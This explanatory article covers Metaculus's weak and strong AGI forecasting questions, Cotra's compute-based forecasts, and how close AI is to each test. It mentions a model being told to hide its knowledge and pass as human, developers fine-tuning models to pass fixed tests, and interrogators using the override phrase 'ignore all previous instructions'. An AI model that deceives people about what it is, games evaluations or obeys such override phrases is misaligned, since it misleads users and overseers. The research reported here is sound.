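# Metaculus AGI questions and the definition of transformative AI in compute-based forecasts

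## Two kinds of forecast and the dates they give

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people do, or transformative AI (TAI), AI with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Both terms are too imprecise to put a date on, so forecasters replace them with narrower criteria, which differ from one forecaster to another.

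Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks its users when a single AI system will pass a fixed list of tests. In her 2020 "biological anchors" model, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain and other biological quantities as a guide, and then worked out when a developer could pay for it. The Metaculus dates now fall in 2027 and 2030, while Cotra's model gave 2052.

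### Metaculus questions and medians

Metaculus users state probabilities rather than place bets. The site pools these probabilities and, once the outcome is known, scores each user on how much probability they gave to what happened.

Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding when it has been answered. In its user guide, Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. The criteria override the background text if the two conflict, and normally only the site's administrators can decide that an event has met them. The administrators resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. If a source that the criteria rely on no longer exists, the administrators look for a functional equivalent, unless the question's wording forbids it.

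A Metaculus AGI question resolves when a system passes all the listed tests, even if that system changes very little. If a system transformed the economy without ever taking the tests, the question would stay open.

On a "when" question, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus combines these into a community forecast, based on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and publishes three dates from it. The community forecast gives the event a 25% chance of happening by the lower quartile, 50% by the community median, and 75% by the upper quartile.

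The weak AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened in January 2020. The strong AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened that August with a harder list of tests. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weak question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the strong one, from about 1,900.

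The weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a date already a month in the past. Metaculus asks for the day on which a system satisfies the criteria, which administrators may confirm only later, so a forecaster can reasonably believe that an existing system would already pass. Other users may not have updated old forecasts. The published quartiles do not distinguish between these two groups.

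The medians also move, and not always in the same direction, so any Metaculus figure needs its date of issue beside it. The weak question's median was 11 December 2026 around January 2025 and April 2027 by August 2025, and it has since moved a few months later. The strong question's median moved earlier, from July 2032 in August 2025 to November 2030 now. The gap between the two medians therefore shrank from more than five years to a little over three in fourteen months, although the definitions of the two events did not change.

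### How a compute-based model produces a date

*Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's layperson's summary of Cotra's work, describes training a modern AI system as a massive amount of trial and error. Each trial requires arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a system's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A compute-based forecast estimates how much training compute a given kind of AI would need, and then the year when somebody could afford that much.

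The compute requirement is the more uncertain half of the forecast, and Cotra spread probability over a wide range of values. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the main timeline forecasts, her range runs from 10^24 FLOP, the low end of an estimate based on the computation in one human lifetime, to 10^52 FLOP, the high end of one based on all of evolution.

Three trends determine how much training compute is affordable. Hardware gets cheaper, so a dollar buys more FLOP; algorithms improve, so the same result takes fewer FLOP; and developers become willing to spend more, within limits that depend on gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. If S is the dollars available for one training run in a given year, H is the FLOP that a dollar buys, and G is the factor by which algorithms have improved since the base year, then the affordable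 amount of compute, in base-year FLOP, is S × H × G. The probability that training is affordable by that year is the share of the requirement distribution at or below this product.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose that in 2020 a developer can spend $10 million and a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP, so the developer can buy 10^24 FLOP. Spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow tenfold every decade. Their product therefore grows a thousandfold per decade, reaching 10^27 in 2030, 10^30 in 2040, 10^33 in 2050, and 10^39 in 2070, when the training run costs $1 trillion. The modeller gives a 20% chance that the AI in question needs 10^27 FLOP, 30% that it needs 10^30, 20% that it needs 10^33, 20% that it needs 10^39, and 10% that no amount of compute would be enough. Adding these up gives a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 (the median), 70%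 by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

Either of two changes would push that median to 2050. The modeller could choose a more demanding event, one that needs a thousand times more compute in every case. Or she could keep the event but assume that spending will stay at $10 million permanently, in which case the affordable amount of compute grows only a hundredfold per decade and reaches 10^30 ten years later. The date alone doesn't show whether sheredefined the event or revised her expectations about spending.

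Strictly speaking, such a model estimates when the computing needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. Karnofsky lists this as one reason the biological anchors forecast could be too early, because a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the relevant task, and any of these might prove harder than paying for the computers. He also lists reasons it could be too late, chiefly that somebody may find a much cheaper way to train, and on balance he thought those more likely to prove right. When he wrote, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks needing days or months of thought per try would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast that cost falls.

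Some forecasters still use the method without its basis in biology. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, begin by estimating the "effective compute" (roughly, training compute adjusted for better algorithms) needed to reach their milestone, the automation of coding at an AI company. They base this estimate on measurements of current AI systems, such as how much those systems speed up software engineers.

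### The dates side by side

| Forecast | Issued | Event | 50% date | Other points on the same forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | October 2026 | One AI system meets the easier list of tests | 3 September 2027 | 25% by 23 September 2026; 75% by 1 November 2029 |
| Metaculus, strong AGI question | October 2026 | One AI system meets the harder list | 8 November 2030 | 25% by 26 March 2028; 75% by October 2036 |
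| Cotra's biological anchors model | 2020 | Training TAI becomes affordable | 2052 | 8% by 2030; 78% by 2100 |
| Cotra's own updated forecast | 2022 | TAI, with a lower bar than in 2020 | 2040 | 15% by 2030; 97% by 2100 |

In the 2020 row, TAI means software that would make GWP grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. The figures for both of Cotra's forecasts come from Epoch AI, which fitted a curve to the published points to fill some gaps in the forecasts it reviewed. People usually round the 2052 figure to 2050, and Karnofsky puts the 50% point at about 2055. These dates are loose readings of one result, and no conclusion should depend on the differences between them.

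The forecasts in the oldest and newest rows were made six years apart, which must explain some of the gap between 2052 and 2027, since the Metaculus forecasters have seen six years of AI progress that Cotra had not. Epoch AI's review allows a comparison closer in time. On 11 October 2022, the Metaculus median for "Artificial General Intelligence" was 2039, and Cotra's median from the same year was 2040. However, Metaculus users were forecasting when AI would pass a set of tests, while Cotra was forecasting when AI would bring about a transformation. If the transformation is harder to reach, the two forecasts disagree about how fast AI will advance, even though their dates are close.

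### What a median leaves out

The two 2022 forecasts had medians a year apart but differed more at later dates. Epoch AI's figures put the Metaculus forecast for AGI at 83% by 2100 and 90% by 2193. Cotra's forecast for TAI reached 90% by 2077 and 97% by 2100.

A median date does not depend on how the probability beyond it is distributed. In the toy example, half of the probability was on requirements above 10^30 FLOP, and most of that half became dates between 2050 and 2070. If another modeller decided that no amount of compute would be enough in any of those cases, her median would still be 2040, but she would give the event a 50% chance of never happening. If she moved one more percentage point to "never", she would have no median date.

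Forecasts of AI dates nearly always have a longer tail on the late side. On both Metaculus questions the upper quartile is more than twice as far from the median as the lower quartile is, and for the strong question a quarter of the probability falls after October 2036. In August 2025 the community gave 1.4% to a date after 2199 on the strong question and 2.3% to a date after 2200 on the weak one, even though the weak question has the earlier median. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site does score probability placed beyond the end of the range, but points for being right about the year 2200 are too far off to give users much incentive to be accurate, so small percentages on such late dates deserve little trust.

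The probability that a forecast puts on late dates is easy to overlook until someone combines forecasts or leaves part of one out. Epoch AI's staff averaged five models, giving half the weight to biological anchors and half to models with later medians, several of them beyond 2100. The average reached a 10% probability of transformative AI in 2032, only a year later than biological anchors alone, but its median was 2089.

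Leaving out "never" has the opposite effect. A forecaster might give 40% to an event happening by 2040, a further 10% to it happening by 2060, 30% to some later date and 20% to never. Her median is 2060. If a survey asks her for the median date assuming that the event happens at some point, 40 of the remaining 80 points fall by 2040, so her answer becomes 2040 even though her beliefs are the same.

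On 5 November 2026, after the date of the Metaculus figures in the table, the research group METR reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Her remark interprets only some of the evidence, and concerns superintelligence, so it does not replace her 2040 median for transformative AI.

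Days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This is a definition effect, in which one source gives different dates for different definitions. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That difference is a source effect, because the forecasters disagree about the same event.

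In the table, the event being forecast changes whenever the source does, so the four dates alone don't show how much the sources would disagree if they all dated the same event.

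## The Metaculus test for weakly general AI

Four tests decide the weak AGI question, which has the earliest median in the table above. Anthony (2020), the Metaculus user who wrote the question, chose tasks that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete. A single AI system must be able to:

1. reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
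2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
3. reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of an SAT (the American college admission exam) from around 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages;
4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

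### The Loebner Silver criterion

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind for chatbots. In *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, hold_my_fish (2023) reconstructed the format of the finals from archived web pages. The finals had four judges and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one chatbot and one person for 25 minutes. A chatbot that fooled half of the judges would win the silver medal. The 2018 winner, Mitsuku, took only the bronze. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it.

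Nobody can win the Loebner Prize's silver medal any more, so a comparable test has to replace it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked about the medal itself, and the administrators resolved it as ambiguous.

The best-known recent result comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The study recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

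Some of the AI systems received only a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't claim to know much. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system over the real person as the human. If they couldn't tell the two apart, the figure would be around 50%.

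| AI system | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA served as a check because it would also have scored about 50% if interrogators had been guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person.

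This still falls short of the Metaculus criterion. Metaculus administrators read the criterion as an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", noting that judges in past Loebner contests had put Winograd schema questions to the chatbots. Jones and Bergen used lay interrogators, gave them a fifth of the time, and didn't reward them for being right. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried a "jailbreak" such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Few of them did either, though an informed judge would probably start with these methods.

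However, the exit survey showed that interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting the models. Expertise might therefore help judges less than the administrators suppose, although the study did not test this. Jones and Bergen left expert judges and longer conversations to future work.

hold_my_fish considered this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent, who can look for a weak point and keep pressing on it. The same post reported that two minutes with an unpractised judge was usually enough to expose a chatbot. That was in 2023, and Jones and Bergen's results have overtaken it. The argument about the opponent still applies to a 25-minute session with an informed judge. The strong AGI question goes further and asks for a two-hour test.

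A system can also fail this criterion by showing too much knowledge. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, observed that a chatbot that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something tended to be right. The persona prompt instructs the model to hide what it knows, so the same system must appear ignorant to the judges and also do well on the SAT.

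On the administrators' reading, Jones and Bergen's study does not show that any system has met the Loebner Silver criterion.

### Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence in which a pronoun could grammatically refer to either of two things, and only knowledge of the world settles which. In "The sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the sofa. Changing "wide" to "narrow" makes "it" refer to the door. A robust version of the test leaves out sentences that a program could get right from word associations alone.

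In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, claimed that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. A month later, Blockchain.News described such claims as discussion points rather than peer-reviewed results.

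The claims about the Winograd test and the SAT are plausible, but they concern models released in 2020 and 2023, and neither is based on a result from 2025 or 2026. Even if GPT-3 passed a Winograd test, it may not have met the criterion, which requires a robust version of the test. Blockchain.News misreported the SAT threshold as a score of 75%. The criterion is the 75th percentile among students, which in 2016 meant 600 points out of 800.

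Current models can very likely do both tasks. The doubt is about the fuller wording of the SAT criterion, which requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are acceptable if they are arguably distinct from SAT questions. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, where old SAT papers are easy to find, and they rarely publish a full list of the training data. A strict reading of the condition could disqualify almost every leading model from one of the easiest tests on the list, and an outsider would have no way to check. Few models would be disqualified if the condition were read as a ban on drilling a model for the exam.

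### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores the rooms of a pyramid, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps. The game became a standard problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the points it scores. Points are scarce at the start, so a program that presses buttons at random almost never earns any and has nothing to learn from.

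Finishing the first level does not satisfy the criterion. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player needs only three of the four keys to finish, and can collect them while visiting as few as 15 of the 24 rooms. A high score or a cleared level therefore does not show that a system has explored the whole map.

*TopoExplore* (2026) reports results for all 24 rooms. It compares a new exploration method with Go-Explore, an established algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. In 50 runs of each method, Go-Explore reached the last room 62% of the time and the new method 60%. Go-Explore's successful runs took a median of 42 million frames of play.

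The game runs at 60 frames per second, so the 100-hour limit is 100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames. Go-Explore's median of 42 million frames is about 194 hours, nearly twice the limit. It reached its fifth room in a median of 0.99 million frames, or under five hours, so it spent most of its time on later rooms. These conversions assume that the paper counts every frame the game displays. Some Atari research counts only every fourth frame, and if this paper does the same, the times would be four times longer. If the median is 194 hours, a few runs may still have finished within 100.

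Even a Go-Explore run within the limit would leave the question open, because a single system must meet all four criteria and Go-Explore can't hold a conversation or take an exam.

General-purpose models have recently become much better at games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

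The same month, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play the puzzle game Portal from start to finish, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The software paused the game while the model generated its next move and sent it screenshots along with its character's position. The criterion for Montezuma's Revenge might allow pausing, since it counts the "equivalent" of real-time play, but it would not allow supplying the position, because the system may use only visual input. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark.

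Both results suggest that a current general model could come close to exploring all 24 rooms, but neither demonstrates this on Montezuma's Revenge, so this criterion also remains unmet.

### The "unified" clause and fine-tuning

Anthony required a single "unified" system to have all four abilities. The system should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while playing a video game. He said this requirement was meant to exclude systems "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks, not to test introspection as an extra ability.

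A company could build a website that sends exam pages to one program, conversation to a second and the Atari game to Go-Explore. Users would see a single product that did everything on the list, but the clause would exclude it. A harder case is a general model that writes and trains its own game-playing program, then has that program play the game. The general model could narrate the game and identify what is on the screen, but the part that learned to play would be a specialized program. Anthony's wording doesn't make clear whether that counts as one system.

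A common worry about fixed lists of tests is that developers can train for them. The four criteria have been public since 2020, so a developer could fine-tune a language model (train it further) on examples of pronoun puzzles, exam-style mathematics, casual conversation and recordings of the game. The model might then pass all four tests without improving at anything else, and calling it general on that basis would be a mistake.

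The "unified" clause only partly answers this objection. A fine-tuned model is a single network, not a set of specialist systems cobbled together, and the developer could also train it to explain its answers and describe the screen. Anthony's examples would then not exclude such a model. A model that could do only these four tasks would still fall short of his broader aim, a single system applicable to many problems, but he named no further problems to test it on, so somebody would have to judge how many are enough.

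Two of the criteria limit this kind of training more directly. The SAT criterion restricts how many past exams the model may train on, and the game criterion sets a 100-hour limit on the play it may learn from. A developer who used thousands of hours of recordings would presumably break that limit. The Turing and Winograd criteria have no such limits.

Jones and Bergen asked whether the model or the people who wrote the persona prompt deserved the credit for passing with it, and called this "a distinction without a difference". They added that developers could fine-tune a model to behave the same way. Their view seems right for the Turing test, where all that matters is how the system comes across. For the list as a whole, fine-tuning is less of a worry now than it was in 2020. Today's leading models can already write software and answer questions in many fields, and a fine-tuned one would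 probably keep most of that breadth. But then the evidence for its generality would come from what it could do before the fine-tuning, and passing the four tests would add little.

### Why the slowest criterion sets the date

The question's answer is the earliest date by which any single system has met all four criteria. This is the date the last criterion is first met, provided the same system is the first to meet every criterion. The answer can be later if different systems are first on different criteria. Mollick's three successes came from three different models, so they do not show that any one of those models could pass all the tests he ticked off.

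Suppose a hypothetical forecaster is certain that the latest models already meet the Turing, Winograd and SAT criteria, and gives a 50% chance that one of them will meet the game criterion by the end of 2028. Her probability for the whole list by then is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 50%, so her median is the end of 2028. If a new model then gets a perfect score on the SAT, her median doesn't change, because it depends only on her forecast for the game criterion.

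Now suppose she reads the administrators' note about well-informed judges and is no longer sure about the Turing test. If the two criteria are independent, she multiplies their probabilities:

| By the end of | Game criterion met | Turing criterion met | Both met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| 2028 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 2029 | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| 2030 | 70% | 90% | 63% |

Her median moves to late 2029, about a year later, even though she still thinks the Turing criterion is the easier of the two. This effect grows with the number of conditions. With four independent criteria, each would need a probability of about 84% for the chance of meeting all four to reach 50%, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. If each had a probability of 50%, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%.

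Independence is probably the wrong assumption, since a model that improves at one task tends to improve at others. If the same improvement would meet both criteria, the probability of meeting both could be as high as the lower of the two figures, 50% by the end of 2028, and her median would not move. A forecaster who multiplies four probabilities without accounting for this correlation will get a date that is too late.

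### Why the question is still open

The median date has moved later over the same years in which AI, by Mollick's count, met most of the criteria. In May 2023, according to hold_my_fish, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would satisfy all four criteria by July 2024. When a user of Manifold, a site for betting with play money, opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus date was 18 October 2025. By late October 2025 it was 17 October 2027, and a year later it was still in the autumn of 2027. The question was open in late October 2026, and there is no confirmation that it had resolved by December.

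One explanation is that at least one criterion is hard, though supporters of this explanation disagree about which. hold_my_fish chose the Turing test, while Mollick thinks AI has passed that and only the game, Montezuma's Revenge, is left. One bettor on the Manifold market gave the game and the "unified" clause as reasons to bet against.

Another possibility is that the tests are within reach but nobody has run all of them on one system. Researchers who work on Montezuma's Revenge mostly build specialised agents, and those who study the Turing test have no reason to make their chatbots play Atari games. A Loebner-style final also takes hours of expert judges' time. A company would gain little from organising all this to settle a question on a forecasting site.

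Forecasts on the separate parts give some support to this second explanation. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to new predictions with a community forecast of 60%, while the median for the full list was about December 2026. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of 29 April 2026 for learning the game in under 30 minutes of play. That was well before the median for the full list, even though the full list allows 100 hours. Forecasters seem to have expected the parts to be achieved before the full list. The comparison is rough, because only 62 people had forecast the 30-minute question, and they may have been more optimistic than the 1,700 or so who had forecast the full list.

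The resolution procedure counts against the second explanation. Metaculus accepts either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. If anyone disputes this, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. A company that was sure of its model could therefore make such a statement without running every test. The question was still open in October 2026, which suggests that no developer had made a claim strong enough to settle it, perhaps because they aren't confident or don't care.

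On balance, difficulty explains more of the delay for the Turing test, where interrogators had only five minutes and rarely asked the most effective questions. For Montezuma's Revenge, Astra's results make a lack of attempts the more likely explanation. If so, part of the remaining wait in the Metaculus forecast is for somebody to try, and the resolution date could even be in the past, because Metaculus dates the event to the first public description of the successful system and its capabilities.

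## The Metaculus test for the first general AI system

The strong AGI question has a median about three years later than the weak one. It keeps a Turing test and the "unified" clause, replaces the Atari game with a physical task, and tests knowledge and programming with two research benchmarks. A single AI system must be able to:

1. reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files;
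2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions, when it has suitable robotic hardware;
3. average at least 90% across all subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one attempt at each.

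Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the first three criteria as they stood in March 2026. The 90% threshold for APPS was in place by February 2025, when *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) compared the AGI questions on several forecasting sites.

### The two-hour Turing test

The judges in this test are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to expose the machine. They have nearly five times as long as a judge in a Loebner final and 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

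Judges can also test participants with images and audio. A judge could ask each participant to photograph a hand next to a spoon, or to hum a tune and send the recording. Participants exchange files as in a messaging app, so the AI system doesn't have to manage a live call.

Commercial chatbots also have habits that would reveal them as machines. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, a typical chatbot refuses in the language of its developer's policy, as few people would. A developer would need to build a version without these habits and then arrange the test, so a system could be intelligent enough to pass and still never do so.

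Jones and Bergen's short, text-only conversations don't meet this criterion, and nobody has confirmed a pass in a two-hour test since their 2025 study.

The criterion also doesn't specify what share of the judges the system must fool or how much the judges should know about AI. Metaculus administrators decide whether a test was well designed.

Matthew Barnett, who has written several Metaculus questions about AI, tried to fill these gaps in July 2022 with the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). He offered it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than an earlier one. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the human participants are all experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try their best to expose the AI system and the human participants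 try their best to show that they are human. The human participants' effort matters because a bored or evasive participant makes the machine look better.

Barnett also set a pass mark, which requires at least 50% of the judges to rate the AI system as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, 20% is one person, so a judge who names any of the five as the likeliest impostor counts in the system's favour. A judge guessing at random would do that five times out of six. With only one human participant, the judge has to rate the system as more human than that person, and a random guess would do that half the time. The pass mark is therefore easier to reach with more human participants, even though Barnett's conditions on who takes part are strict.

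The median forecast on Metaculus for Barnett's question was 4 December 2028 in February 2025 and 10 May 2029 that October. Forecasters were more optimistic on an older question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (Barnett, 2020), which asked about a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025, 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance that AI would pass that test before 2030, while the 175 forecasters on the later question gave a little over 50% by the same deadline. The later question's stricter rules may explain the difference, but so may the different groups of forecasters.

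### MMLU and its answer key

In early 2025 Ånestrand found a score of 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 1.3 points below the 90% threshold. Today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o and almost certainly exceed the threshold, though developers have less reason to publish scores on a test that no longer distinguishes between strong models.

Errors in the answer key might be a more lasting obstacle, because a model loses marks for giving the right answer when the key is wrong. If e is the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, k is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and g is the chance that its answer matches a wrong one in the key, the model's score is (1 − e) × k + e × g.

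If the model never matches a wrong answer in the key (g = 0) and 5% of the key is wrong, it needs about 94.7% on the correctly keyed questions to score 90% overall. With 8% wrong it needs 97.8%, and with more than 10% wrong it can't reach 90%.

GPT-4o scored 88.7%, so at least that share of the answer key must be right, unless the model matched some wrong answers by luck or because it had seen the test in training. Barring such matches, at most 11.3% of the key is wrong, and the error rate would have to be near that maximum to put the threshold out of reach. Errors probably make the 90% average harder to achieve, but not impossible.

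Errors in MMLU's answer key could have mattered much more under the older wording, which Metaculus users were still forecasting on in February 2025. That wording also required a score of at least 75% in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If 30% of the answers in one subject were wrong, a perfect expert would score about 70% there and fail the criterion, although the same errors would lower the average across all subjects by only about half a percentage point. By March 2026, the question no longer included the 75% minimum and required only an average score.

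### Interview-level programming problems

APPS has introductory, interview and competition levels of difficulty. The criterion uses the interview level and measures "top-1 strict accuracy". Top-1 means that the model generates only one program for each problem. Strict means that the program must pass every test case.

The last widely reported scores were far below 90%. On the introductory problems, the easiest level, a Metaculus question on the best APPS scores recorded 7.08% for 2022 and 54.5% for 2023. Forecasters' median predictions for 2024 and 2025 were 73.4% and 84.2%, still below 90%.

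Ånestrand found a score of 22% for a method using GPT-4 and guessed that o3, a later OpenAI model, would exceed 50%. Ånestrand based the guess on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in existing software. GPT-4 had scored 22.4% on that benchmark and o3 71.7%. The tasks differ enough that this is weak evidence even about o3, and it doesn't directly measure the models of 2026. Those models write software far better, and they seem able to score 90% on interview-level problems.

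Ånestrand worried that errors in the APPS dataset might interfere with the test. Such errors matter more here than in MMLU because strict accuracy requires a program to pass every test case for a problem. Suppose each problem has 20 test cases and each test case has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 90%, so even a perfect programmer would score only about 90%. These error rates are invented, but they show how a small share of bad test cases could keep a very capable system just below the threshold.

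### Building the Ferrari

The 312 T4 was Ferrari's 1979 Formula One car. A 1:8 scale model of it is over half a metre long. The criterion links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher of model kits. A robot would have to work out the next step from the guide, find the right part among many, hold it in place and fasten it, often with small screws.

In the Epoch AI report *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on tasks that need similar skills. They put furniture assembly in the lowest of five categories, "early research stage", because robots had demonstrated only parts of it. They rated connecting cables inside a PC and inserting small objects one category higher. The table lists the closest demonstrations in their report and an older robot that worked from picture instructions.

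| Demonstration | What the robot did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, simple shelf | Positioned planks precisely for screwing | A person did all the screwing; the robot handled one type of plank, and the last one had special handles |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables | The ports were on the outside of the computer, within easy reach |
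| CATL, a battery maker | Attached flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability, by its own account | A single factory task, with no multi-step build |
| SkildAI | Put earphones in their charging case and corrected its own misalignments | Other objects; it was also at least three times slower than a person |
| Physical Intelligence | Unlocked a lockbox and a door with a key | Other locks; it was about five times slower than a person |
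| Vicarious AI, 2019 | Followed picture instructions for tasks such as arranging objects in a circle | Any furniture or model kit |

Only the last row involves reading instructions. According to Fortune (2019), Dileep George and colleagues at Vicarious AI gave their robot a repertoire of 500 general concepts, which it used to interpret visual manuals. Fortune suggested that such robots might one day assemble IKEA furniture, but the team had not demonstrated this.

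Most recent robots learn by imitation instead. A person remotely controls the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings, according to the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. If a developer collected recordings of people building this exact Ferrari, the resulting robot might build the car perfectly without using the guide, and it isn't clear that this would count as having "general robotic capabilities".

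IEEE Spectrum describes two physical limits of the imitation method. The human operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. These limits matter when a part has to click into place or a screw starts to cross its thread. However, the roboticist in the Scientific American interview had expected a robot to need force sensing to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Within months of his setting the challenge, Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, and he said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

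The Metaculus test is more lenient than Rivière and Denain's in some respects. Rivière and Denain's furniture test requires a robot to build a model it hasn't trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person would. Metaculus's Ferrari criterion has no time limit and doesn't explicitly ban practising with the same kit.

### One demonstration is enough

The criteria for the Turing test and the model car accept a single successful demonstration, or a sufficiently similar one. The Turing criterion also requires the system to pass "reliably", which a single pass doesn't show.

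The rule helps most with assembly, because robots fail so often. Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate at around 52% across a set of short household challenges. Assembling a kit takes many more steps. If it took 100 steps and the robot succeeded at each one 99% of the time, it would finish 37% of its attempts (0.99^100). At 95% per step, it would finish only 0.6%. But Metaculus would accept a single complete build, and a developer who made about 117 attempts would have an even chance of getting one. Robots that notice and correct their mistakes would do better than this.

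The rule has no equivalent for MMLU and APPS, where the score is already an average over a large number of questions.

As on the weak question, a confident, credible statement from the developers can be enough without a demonstration. The vote by the author and two AI experts only settles disputes on the weak question, but it can resolve the strong question by itself under the wording that Metaculus used before the 75% minimum disappeared.

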